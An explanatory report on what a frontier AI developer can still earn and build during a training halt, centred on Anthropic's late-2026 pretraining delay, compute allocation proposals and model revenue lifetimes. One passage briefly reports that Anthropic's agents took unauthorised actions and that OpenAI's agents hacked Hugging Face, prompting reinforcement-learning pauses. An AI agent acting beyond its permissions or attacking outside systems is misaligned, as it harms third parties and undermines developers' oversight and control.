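# What a frontier AI developer can still earn and build while training is halted

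## What stops and what goes on when training is halted

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A training halt is a period in which such a company stops some or all of the work that would produce a more capable model, either by choice or on a government's order. The company stays in business, with finished models, paying customers, engineers and a great deal of computing capacity. What it earns and builds with these affects how much the halt costs, and therefore whether a developer would accept one.

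Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off training its next model. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry needs to slow down. Which work the delay stopped and which could continue depends on how such a model is developed.

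### Making, selling and paying for a frontier model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text and other data, and the model predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors slightly. A frontier run occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

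Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people will pay for. Engineers train the model further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, in a simulated workplace called an environment. A grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can post-train the same pretrained model more than once and sell each result as a new version, so a company with no pretraining run under way may still have new models to release.

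Inference means running a finished model to produce answers, without changing its weights. Customers pay for it by subscription or by the amount of text they process. The developer also runs inference for itself, both for reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of attempts, and for its own researchers, who work with the models. The researchers' use has become important. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

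All three stages need computing capacity, or compute, which is the largest expense. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, an account of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, put adjusted operating income for the same period at $1.62 billion. That leaves about $5.7 billion for everything else, including salaries, data and sales. (The adjusted figure excludes pay in shares, so the true cost of staff is higher.) These totals do not separate the chips used to train models from those used to serve customers, although a halt affects the two very differently.

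Few of these bills shrink when training stops. Anthropic must still pay its staff, and it must pay for most of its contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it.

### Four kinds of halt

People use the word "pause" for at least four different measures, and each leaves different activities open.

| Kind of halt | What stops | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run | The start of one large run | Sell and launch models, post-train the models it has, run smaller experiments, build products |
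| Stopping all capabilities research | Pretraining, post-training that raises capability, and the experiments behind both | Sell existing models, build products on them, do safety and security research |
| Withholding a finished model | Sale of that model | Sell older models, pretrain and post-train others, use the withheld model internally |
| Imposing a waiting period | Use of a new model to develop its successors, for a set time | Sell the new model, test it, continue capabilities research with older models |

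Delaying a single run is the narrowest way to stop training. It frees the chips the run would have used, but only for the length of the delay, and the developer still has to pay for the run later. Meanwhile, researchers can keep looking for better training methods to use in the run.

No frontier developer has stopped all capabilities research, meaning the experiments, data work and training that aim to make models more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. The nearest precedents are partial pauses. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement-learning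 environments for unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents took unauthorised actions. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

A complete stop would also require a line between capabilities research and product work, which the narrower measures don't need. Training a model to write better code is plainly capabilities research. Attaching a better search tool to an unchanged model looks like product work, though both give the customer a more capable system. Where the rule-maker draws the line determines much of what the developer can still build. A halt can also disrupt product work. Axios reported that during the summer measures, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features.

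Withholding a finished model has nearly the opposite economics from delaying a training run. The developer gives up revenue immediately and frees no training compute, because it has already paid for the training. It frees only the capacity it had set aside to serve the new model's customers. Unless the developer also restricts its own use of the model, its researchers can keep using it to build the next one, advancing the frontier while the public waits.

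Under a waiting period, by contrast, the developer may sell the new model from the first day but may not use it to improve later ones until the period ends. In the meantime, it loses whatever extra help the new model would have given its researchers compared with the old one. That could be a real loss if AI assistance accounts for as much of Anthropic's pace as METR believes, but customers would not notice it for some time.

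### What Anthropic halted in November 2026

Anthropic's announcement combined three of these measures. One paragraph of the essay, reposted by the LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, covers the pretraining delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, chiefly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January.

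Smaller-scale research continued. According to a footnote that Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes from a TechCrunch report, this work will make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay". Outside forecasters think it will make up for nearly all of it. Lifland's median estimate is that the halt will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

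Anthropic had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harmful use, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Some launches were delayed as a result. Anthropic separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

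The hold on releases costs Anthropic sales now from models it has already paid to train, while the pretraining delay costs it sales later, around the time the successor would otherwise have reached the market. Some press reports confused the two delays. Johnson, for example, describes a six-week postponement of the latest model's release, but the model due to begin pretraining in November did not exist yet, so Anthropic could not have sold it this winter.

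The third measure was a 14-day waiting period. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier" and bars its use in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presented it as an experiment. For legislation, he proposed a period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

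Anthropic also moved staff to work other than building its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in recent months the company had transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Part of the work is securing the company's internal systems, where it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

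Customers saw almost no effect from the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as still available, with nothing withdrawn. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so Anthropic entered the delay with recently released products.

Investors did not appear troubled either. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated all weekend.

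A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway, in which case the "delay" would be part of its normal schedule. Another commenter replied that a pretence about something so public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The transfer of more than 100 people also counts against the suspicion, since an ordinary gap between runs would not require it. Still, an outsider cannot settle the question without seeing Anthropic's earlier schedule, and the accounting depends on the answer.

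### Continuing income and offsets

Measuring the cost of a halt means comparing what happens with the halt to what would have happened without it. Continuing income is income the developer would have had either way. An offset is a gain that exists only because of the halt, such as extra income or a saved cost.

A developer can still earn a great deal during a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg for revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.3 billion a week, or nearly $8 billion over a six-week delay, and more if sales have grown since. This money keeps the company solvent, pays for its research, and reduces how much it stands to lose from a halt. But it does not compensate the company for the halt, because almost all of it would have arrived had pretraining begun in November as planned.

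In symbols, let *B* be what the developer would have earned without the halt, *C* the part of it that still arrives, and *O* the offsets. Then

net loss = (*B* − *C*) − *O*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would have earned $20 billion over some period without a halt. With the halt, its existing models still bring in $17 billion, and it earns another $1 billion by selling capacity that training would have used. It has recovered a third of the $3 billion it gave up, leaving a net loss of $2 billion. Comparing the full $18 billion with the $3 billion would wrongly suggest that the halt had paid for itself six times over.

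The period measured has to be long enough to include the loss. A delayed run may reduce sales very little during the six weeks, since the model would still have been in training. Most of the sales are lost months later, when the successor should have been on sale and is not. An account that stopped in January would therefore show almost no loss from Anthropic's delay.

A gain counts as an offset only if the halt caused it. Subscriptions to Claude Haiku 5.5 are continuing income. Income from a customer whom Anthropic could serve only because the halt freed chips is an offset. A product that Anthropic was going to launch this winter anyway is not, though it may count in part if transferred engineers brought the launch forward. Anthropic's researchers would have done much of the smaller-scale research anyway, so the research itself is not an offset. But a training run that begins in January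 can use what they learned in November and December from the start, which a run that began in November could not have done. That improvement to the run counts because it exists only as a result of the delay.

If, as suspected, Anthropic's run would have begun in January anyway, the pretraining delay caused no loss and freed no resources, so no gain made in those weeks can offset it.

Offsets also compete with one another, because each chip can do only one job at a time. A six-week delay frees roughly 1,000 hours on every chip that the run would have occupied. Anthropic can use each of those hours to answer customers' requests, lease it to another company, or give it to safety research or the smaller experiments that make up for part of the delay. If customers' requests take 60% of the freed compute, the other uses share the remaining 40%. An estimate that values each use as if it got all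 the freed compute, then adds the values together, counts the same hours several times.

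## Three views of what a halt costs the developer

Researchers and executives disagree about how much of a halt's cost the developer can offset. Some expect it to recover a large part, because customers will pay for compute that research now uses. Others think extra sales only postpone the loss, since rivals keep training and buyers switch to whichever model is best. A third group objects that a developer that protects its income by improving its models undermines the purpose of the halt.

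### A halt can pay much of its own way

The optimistic case begins with how a frontier developer divides its chips, which earn money right away when they serve customers but not when they run experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, gives an example of a developer that devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research, more than three times the 19% it devotes to customers. The rest goes to misuse classifiers, other research and idle machines.

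The next premise is that serving customers makes money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was profitable on inference and would be very profitable overall if it didn't have to pay for training. Amodei described similar economics in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his simplified model, a developer spends half its compute on training and half on inference, and the inference sells for more than twice what it costs to run.

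Suppose that developer's compute bill is $100 billion. The half that serves customers brings in more than $100 billion, enough to pay for the training half too. If the training half also served customers on the same terms, revenue would pass $200 billion while the bill stayed the same. Neither man was talking about a halt, though, and in a halt the developer would earn the extra profit only if somebody bought what the freed chips could produce.

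The case also needs unmet demand for existing models. Amodei told Patel he thought adoption still trailed what the models could do, even after Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. A large company takes many months longer than a lone programmer to start using a coding tool, because it first has to get legal approval, change its security permissions and rewrite old software. If these delays are holding back sales, demand for today's models should keep growing for a while even if nothing better appears.

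Marina Favaro and Jack Clark take a similar view of adoption in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report of June 2026 on AI's growing part in AI research. They expect major economic changes even if capabilities were to freeze at their present level, because the spread of current models through the economy is at an early stage. (They think a freeze unlikely, and the one they imagine affects every developer at once.)

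The AI Futures Project built a policy on this reasoning in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several ways to slow it within one country. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that only a developer's own staff use. The government could enforce the pause by requiring each developer to use all its compute to run models for outside customers. No compute would be left for training, and any chips that customers did not want would sit idle.

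A looser version sets two minimums, tentatively 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the developer must publish, including the code. The developer may spend the remaining 5% on capabilities research. Having to publish discourages the developer from passing off capabilities research as safety work, since its competitors would get the results free. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the research seemed to be improving safety more than capabilities. Even then, it expects some of the safety research to advance capabilities. In its modelling, the group assumes this effect equals that of another 5% of compute, so the two minimums together would slow a developer about as much as a single rule reserving 90% for customers.

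The group directed most of the compute to customers partly to make the policy bearable. It wants more safety research "while still allowing companies to generate lots of revenue". But a rule about how a company uses its compute can't guarantee that revenue. A developer that started from Larsen and Dean's 19% would have to serve customers with nearly four times as much compute to reach 70%, and more than five times as much to reach 100%. Leaving the extra chips idle would slow AI just as much as using them to serve customers, but the developer would earn nothing from them.

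Larsen and Dean's own proposal, which followed in November, is milder in this respect. Developers would regularly disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used for capabilities research. In their worked example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for research that does not advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. Only the additional 32 percentage points of customer compute can offset the cost to the developer.

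IFP, a Washington think tank, would make the shift conditional. Policymakers would first decide which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would push its compute and staff out of that research and into other work, which could include inference and building new applications. New applications matter commercially because they can create demand for the freed compute as well as meet existing demand.

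### The extra earnings only postpone the loss

Anthropic has made the best-known case against stopping alone. Put together from what its executives and researchers have written and said, and from its share prospectus, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Customers pay frontier prices for a model because it is better than the alternatives.
2. When one developer stops training, its rivals carry on.
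3. Within months the developer that stopped is selling a second-best model, and has to cut its prices or lose customers.
4. The best model also helps to build the next one, so the developer cannot resume where it left off and expect its old position back.

On this view, the developer can't make up for its lost competitive position by using the freed compute to sell more of its existing model, because that model is ageing. The extra sales are largest at the start of the halt, shrink as other developers release better models, and end when training resumes, but the loss of position may last much longer.

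The first premise has support from outside the company. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed with 80,000 Hours a scenario in which freely available models catch up with the frontier every four months. Trillion-dollar companies that depend on selling exclusive models would then have four months to sell each one before a free model undercut it. A halt would put a developer under the same pressure, except that rivals' new models would undercut its own. Some recent evidence also suggests that buyers notice relative quality. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals' in practical use.

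Favaro and Clark write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated pause. A company that kept going could take the lead, and the pause would not start the wider deliberation they want. Their concern is safety and influence, and they say little about sales. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) restates the point in its own words, rather than Anthropic's, as a company falling behind "technically and commercially".

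Anthropic had acted on the same reasoning before the report came out. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the company's safety commitments, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The company replaced the commitment with non-binding goals, regular risk reports, and some safeguards that it recommended to the whole industry.

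Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October for prospective shareholders, who would bear the cost of a halt. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

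That warning supplies the fourth premise, which makes the potential loss far larger than some months of sales. If a developer's future depends on automating its own research before others do, stopping capabilities research interrupts that work, and extra inference revenue would not make up for coming second. Delaying one pretraining run does much less damage on this view, because the research continues.

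The prospectus shows that Anthropic regards a lone slowdown as a competitive danger and was willing to tell investors so, but it is a poor guide to probabilities, since companies list every risk that might later give investors a reason to sue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that, in the same document, Anthropic also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It could therefore accept some loss from a halt and defend the decision.

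The argument depends entirely on rivals continuing to train. If they stop too, most of the loss disappears. Amodei relied on this in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. He wrote that a coordinated approach would allow developers to do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

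Some of Anthropic's critics suspect that a coordinated halt would benefit the leading company. The Fudan analysts quote Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market to protect its position or to slow its competitors while it caught its breath. They add that a general pause would raise the barriers for new entrants. Like Anthropic, these critics think that a developer's position relative to its rivals matters more than anything it might earn during the halt.

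The AI Futures Project proposes binding all American developers at once, so that the remaining rivals would be Chinese. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from imitating American models and using American methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, which it would keep while it slowed down. These estimates compare countries, so they don't apply to a single developer that halted while another American developer continued.

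Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic announced its own delay, though no competitor had committed to do the same. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of its position, but it doesn't refute the argument, under which the loss grows with the length and breadth of the halt. The delay suggests that Anthropic's leaders think the company can afford a short, narrow halt, but it is little evidence of what a year-long one would cost.

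### A halt that leaves room for improvement achieves little

A developer's accountants would welcome any income that makes up for losses from the halt, but people who want the halt for safety reasons have to ask where that income comes from.

On this view, a halt is meant to delay dangerous capabilities and gain time to prepare for them. But customers pay most for greater capability, so the activities that best protect a developer's income tend to be ones the halt was meant to slow, such as better post-training, more efficient inference, and better tools around the model. If a developer recovered its whole loss this way, the most likely explanation would be that the halt had not restricted the important work.

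Lifland expects Anthropic's delay to gain only a few days because research and development continue throughout. That continued work is also why the delay costs Anthropic little. He thinks a 14-day waiting period for every new model would have a greater effect than six weeks without a pretraining run, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

The AI Futures Project proposes the strictest rule, reserving all compute for customers, but admits that it leaves two gaps. Developers might produce training data and store it for later, and human engineers could keep making inference more efficient. Stored data would give the next training run a better start. Cheaper inference would raise profits immediately and, once research resumed, let the same number of chips run more AI researchers.

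Customers could create a third gap. An outside company could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data or attempt reinforcement-learning tasks, and send back the graded results. Or the developer could train on the records of what its customers had done. The group would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from customers. Larsen and Dean try to close the remaining gaps by defining capabilities research broadly. Their definition covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and includes experiments, data filtering and the internal use of models to help with either. They concede that many cases will be hard to classify.

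Revenue from an unchanged model is less of a worry, but it still carries some risk. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement would build up "dry tinder", a large stock of compute used for something other than capabilities research. If the agreement collapsed, developers could switch all of it to research at once, and progress might become very fast. The group considers this less important for a halt in one country, which would probably be short. Customers' payments would finance that stock, so the more a developer earned during a long halt, the more chips it could afford to have available when the halt ended.

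Leicht's argument against pausing, in a blog post called "Press Play To Continue", also depends on the conditions under which development resumes. *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a critical reply, reconstructs it as follows. AI development is going fairly well compared with how it might have gone. There is little spare compute that someone could suddenly use for training, several developers compete at the frontier, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. A pause would put these advantages at risk, and development would probably resume from a worse position. Leicht adds that pausing appeals to the radical wings of both American parties but not to the centre. On this reasoning, stopping now and resuming later would be a blunder, however well the developers got through the pause.

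His critic objects that this treats a pause as a random pick from a fixed set of possible histories. If the present position is better than average, a random pick will on average be worse. But governments could use a pause to negotiate, and developers could use it to secure and study their existing models, so the outcome need not be random. The dispute is partly about how much control anyone would have over events during the halt. Leicht's point about spare compute is the most relevant to the developer's finances. A long halt in which chip-building continued would erode that advantage.

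A halt is also hard to time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog essay, argues that nobody can know in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that begins and ends too early may add no time during the critical period, and could even shorten it. The author prefers limits that can be tightened or loosened, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. Members of the AI Futures Project all favour strong limits once companies would rather lose their human software engineers than their AI, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some of them see clear benefits in starting at once, while others expect an early start to be neutral or only slightly good.

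Lifland's answer to the worry about resuming from a worse position is to avoid resuming on a timetable. The pause he recommends would last while the United States tried to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing its lead. Because the halt has no fixed end, the developer's costs are harder to predict.

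### What would settle the disagreement

The AI Futures Project's writers think that a developer can earn back much of what a halt costs it, and also that a halt achieves little if developers keep improving their models. These views are compatible because, under their proposal, a developer would earn more by selling its existing models in larger quantities. They object to Anthropic's delay because the company can keep improving its models.

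Anthropic's position is also compatible with part of the optimistic case. A developer could sell all its freed compute at a good price in the first two months and still lose far more in the following year than it gained.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, who value both the amount of inference they can get and the quality of the model. A regulator wants more compute for safety research and has to take it from either customers or capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, and taking it from capabilities research delays the better models that would improve their service later. Gan finds that it is better to take the compute from customers when finishing the capabilities research would raise the value of the service by more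 than a threshold amount. Below that threshold, it is worth taking compute from capabilities research as well.

During a halt, a developer can offer customers more of its present model, but they must wait longer for the next one. Whether that is a good trade for the developer depends first on how much more of the present model customers would buy, and at what price. Amodei's account of slow adoption suggests that a good deal of demand remains. Patel was unconvinced, and told him that people blame slow adoption when the model actually can't do the job. Patel argued that an AI system should be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read a company's files in minutes, yet companies hire people all the time. If Patel is right, extra capacity will not bring in many new customers, because potential customers are waiting for a better model, which a halt delays.

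It is also unclear how quickly customers would leave once a rival has a better model. Estimates of the loss from the same halt differ greatly depending on whether they assume four months of exclusive sales or several years of slow corporate adoption. The speed probably varies by customer, since a programmer can change models in an afternoon, while a bank that has spent a year on security approvals would take longer. It also depends on which other developers have stopped training, which is as much a question of policy as of economics.

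The effect of a halt also depends on whether the developer can regain a lost lead. If AI systems now do enough of the research that a better model substantially speeds up work on the next one, a delay of a few months could keep growing after training resumes. If ideas spread quickly between companies, and the developer returns with well-tested methods and more chips, it might recover most of the ground. In its warning to investors, Anthropic assumes something close to the first case.

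Finally, nobody knows exactly how much a developer can improve its models without the work the halt forbids. More improvement would help the developer by reducing its commercial loss, but it would work against advocates of a halt because the halt would gain less time for anyone.

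## How long existing models keep earning

During a halt, a developer's income grows as customers continue to adopt AI, and shrinks because of rivals' releases, falling prices and departing customers. How long an existing model stays worth selling depends on how fast adoption adds income compared with how fast the other changes reduce it.

### Where the money comes from

Metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Under metered use, a customer's software sends text to the model, and the customer pays for every token (a word or part of a word) that goes in or comes out. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The rest of the revenue came from subscriptions. Individual subscribers pay between $20 and $200 a month for an allowance, and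 large companies pay for each seat plus whatever their staff use.

Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms, under purchasing agreements they already have. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that Anthropic books these sales gross, so its reported revenue includes the cloud companies' cut.

Existing models can keep earning this revenue without being changed, but few customers have promised to stay. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". By Sacra's figures, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September 2026, less than it had sold in the previous three months, so contracts alone would not sustain its income through a long halt.

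Income from a fixed model can grow because new customers arrive or existing ones use it more. An agent, a program in which the model carries out a long task by itself, calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. A company's bill can therefore multiply even if it adds no users. Sacra gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Tully reported that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months.

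These figures overstate what a fixed model could earn, because Anthropic released several better models during the year and the older ones could not have done some of the new work. But some of the growth came from slow adopters, who start paying when they finish internal reviews, whether or not a new model has come out.

### What wears the income down

Amodei told Patel that a company can't just serve its current models and never train another, "because then you don't have any demand because you'll fall behind". Patel guessed that such a company would make a profit for two months.

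Estimates of how fast a model falls behind vary widely. *The AI Colander*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), puts the average time a frontier model holds first place at 41 days. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. It adds that switching costs last longer, because customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into the systems they use to test and release software. The two estimates are compatible, since a model can lose first place by a single point and remain nearly as useful as the new leader.

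When models are that close, price matters more. Tunguz notes that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within a point of each other on a general index of ability, while GPT-5.5 cost 28% less to run. A developer in Anthropic's position can cut its prices, but it then earns less from each customer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026.

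Lower prices may not attract enough extra use to make up for the lost income. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. Models that were 10% cheaper had only 0.5–0.7% more use. A 10% price cut with the same effect would reduce income by about 9%. However, the comparison is between different models, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when one model's price falls.

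### How quickly customers move

When a developer releases a better model, most of its customers leave the old one within weeks. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in summer 2025. Within a month of Claude 4's release, the share of Anthropic's users on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. That drop alone is a poor guide to how long a model can keep earning, because most customers who change models stay with the same supplier. Over the previous year, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had kept the same model, and 11% had changed supplier.

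The economist Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, saw the same pattern in OpenRouter's daily traffic from January to April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of competing models hardly moved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then arrived at less than half the price and with a higher score on a well-known coding test, 73% against 60%. Claude 3.7 still carried more traffic and showed no obvious loss. (Fradkin had only about two weeks of data after that launch, and Google at first limited how much people could use the new model.)

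A long halt would take away the upgrade that two-thirds of Menlo's respondents chose. They would have to keep the old model or switch suppliers, and the survey can't show which they would do. The 11% who switched did so while their old supplier was still releasing new models, so a halted developer would probably lose a larger share.

A halted developer could also lose much of its customers' spending while keeping nearly all of those customers, because they can move their work to competitors gradually. Fradkin found that popular applications used several models side by side, and Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, moving work between them as new releases change which is better at a task.

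*State of AI* found that about 40% of the OpenRouter users who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher proportion than among people who started afterwards. The study's explanation is that these were the first models able to do certain jobs, and that customers built their systems around them. Users who adopted OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at launch also stayed, while those who came later soon left. If the explanation is right, a developer in a halt could rely more on its early customers than on those it gained as its model aged.

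Older models can still receive more requests than their successor. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared requests for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received 32% of requests in the sample, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 received 25%.

OpenRouter data probably overstates how fast the whole market switches models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as the most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that large enterprises with negotiated contracts are missing. Enterprises that have tested a model inside their own systems switch more slowly. In consumer products, the old model's traffic falls at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because the developer usually makes each new model the default on release. A halted developer would have no new default to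 introduce, so its existing model would lose consumer traffic only when users moved to a rival's product.

### Whether GPT-5 repaid its cost

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) examines whether a frontier model earns back its development cost before a better one replaces it. The paper treats GPT-5's life as the four months from its release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so the paper counts all the company's sales in that period, including those from older models such as GPT-4o.

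| Estimate for GPT-5's four months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Cost of running the models | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration, excluding research | about $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | about $5 billion |

The revenue estimate comes from reported sales of about $1.5 billion a month. For the running cost, Sevilla and colleagues took reports of what OpenAI spent on inference in 2025 and assigned GPT-5's months a share in proportion to their revenue. Development cost was harder, because nobody can say exactly which experiments contributed to GPT-5. They settled on everything OpenAI spent on research and development between the release of its previous reasoning model, o3, in April and the release of GPT-5 in August. On these figures, gross profit repaid about 40% of the development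 cost. (The group revised its estimates in March 2026, raising the running cost, so older copies show a higher margin.)

Amodei had given Patel a simplified example of a much more profitable business, in which a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. Most of the difference comes from the gross margin, which is 75% in his example and about 30% in Epoch AI's estimate.

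A developer deciding whether to halt has already spent the development money, so it needs to know how much longer its gross profit would continue. At $500 million a month, GPT-5 would have taken ten months to repay the $5 billion. OpenAI replaced it after four, so its short life doesn't show whether it could have kept earning for ten. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the early replacement to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. But OpenAI's monthly sales still grew, from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion at the end of the year.

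Older models may also be more profitable to serve. FutureSearch, a research firm that had forecast OpenAI's margins, later concluded that OpenAI's overall margin rose because use shifted towards cheaper older models and enterprise deals. The economics of the newest models had not improved.

### Anthropic's slower quarter

In the third quarter of 2026, many users thought Anthropic's models had slipped against OpenAI's, so the quarter is a mild test of how falling behind affects revenue. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gave the first figures. Anthropic's amended prospectus put revenue slightly higher, at $17.0 billion, up 47% on the second quarter. Nolan reported that growth in the second quarter had been 144%. The third quarter was also the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before.

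Even the 47% figure overstates how much sales grew during those three months. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, notes that Anthropic was already selling at a rate of $65 billion a year in July, or about $5.4 billion a month. If sales had stayed at that rate through September, the quarter would still have been 41% above the second. Based on the amended total, August and September averaged only 6–7% more than July.

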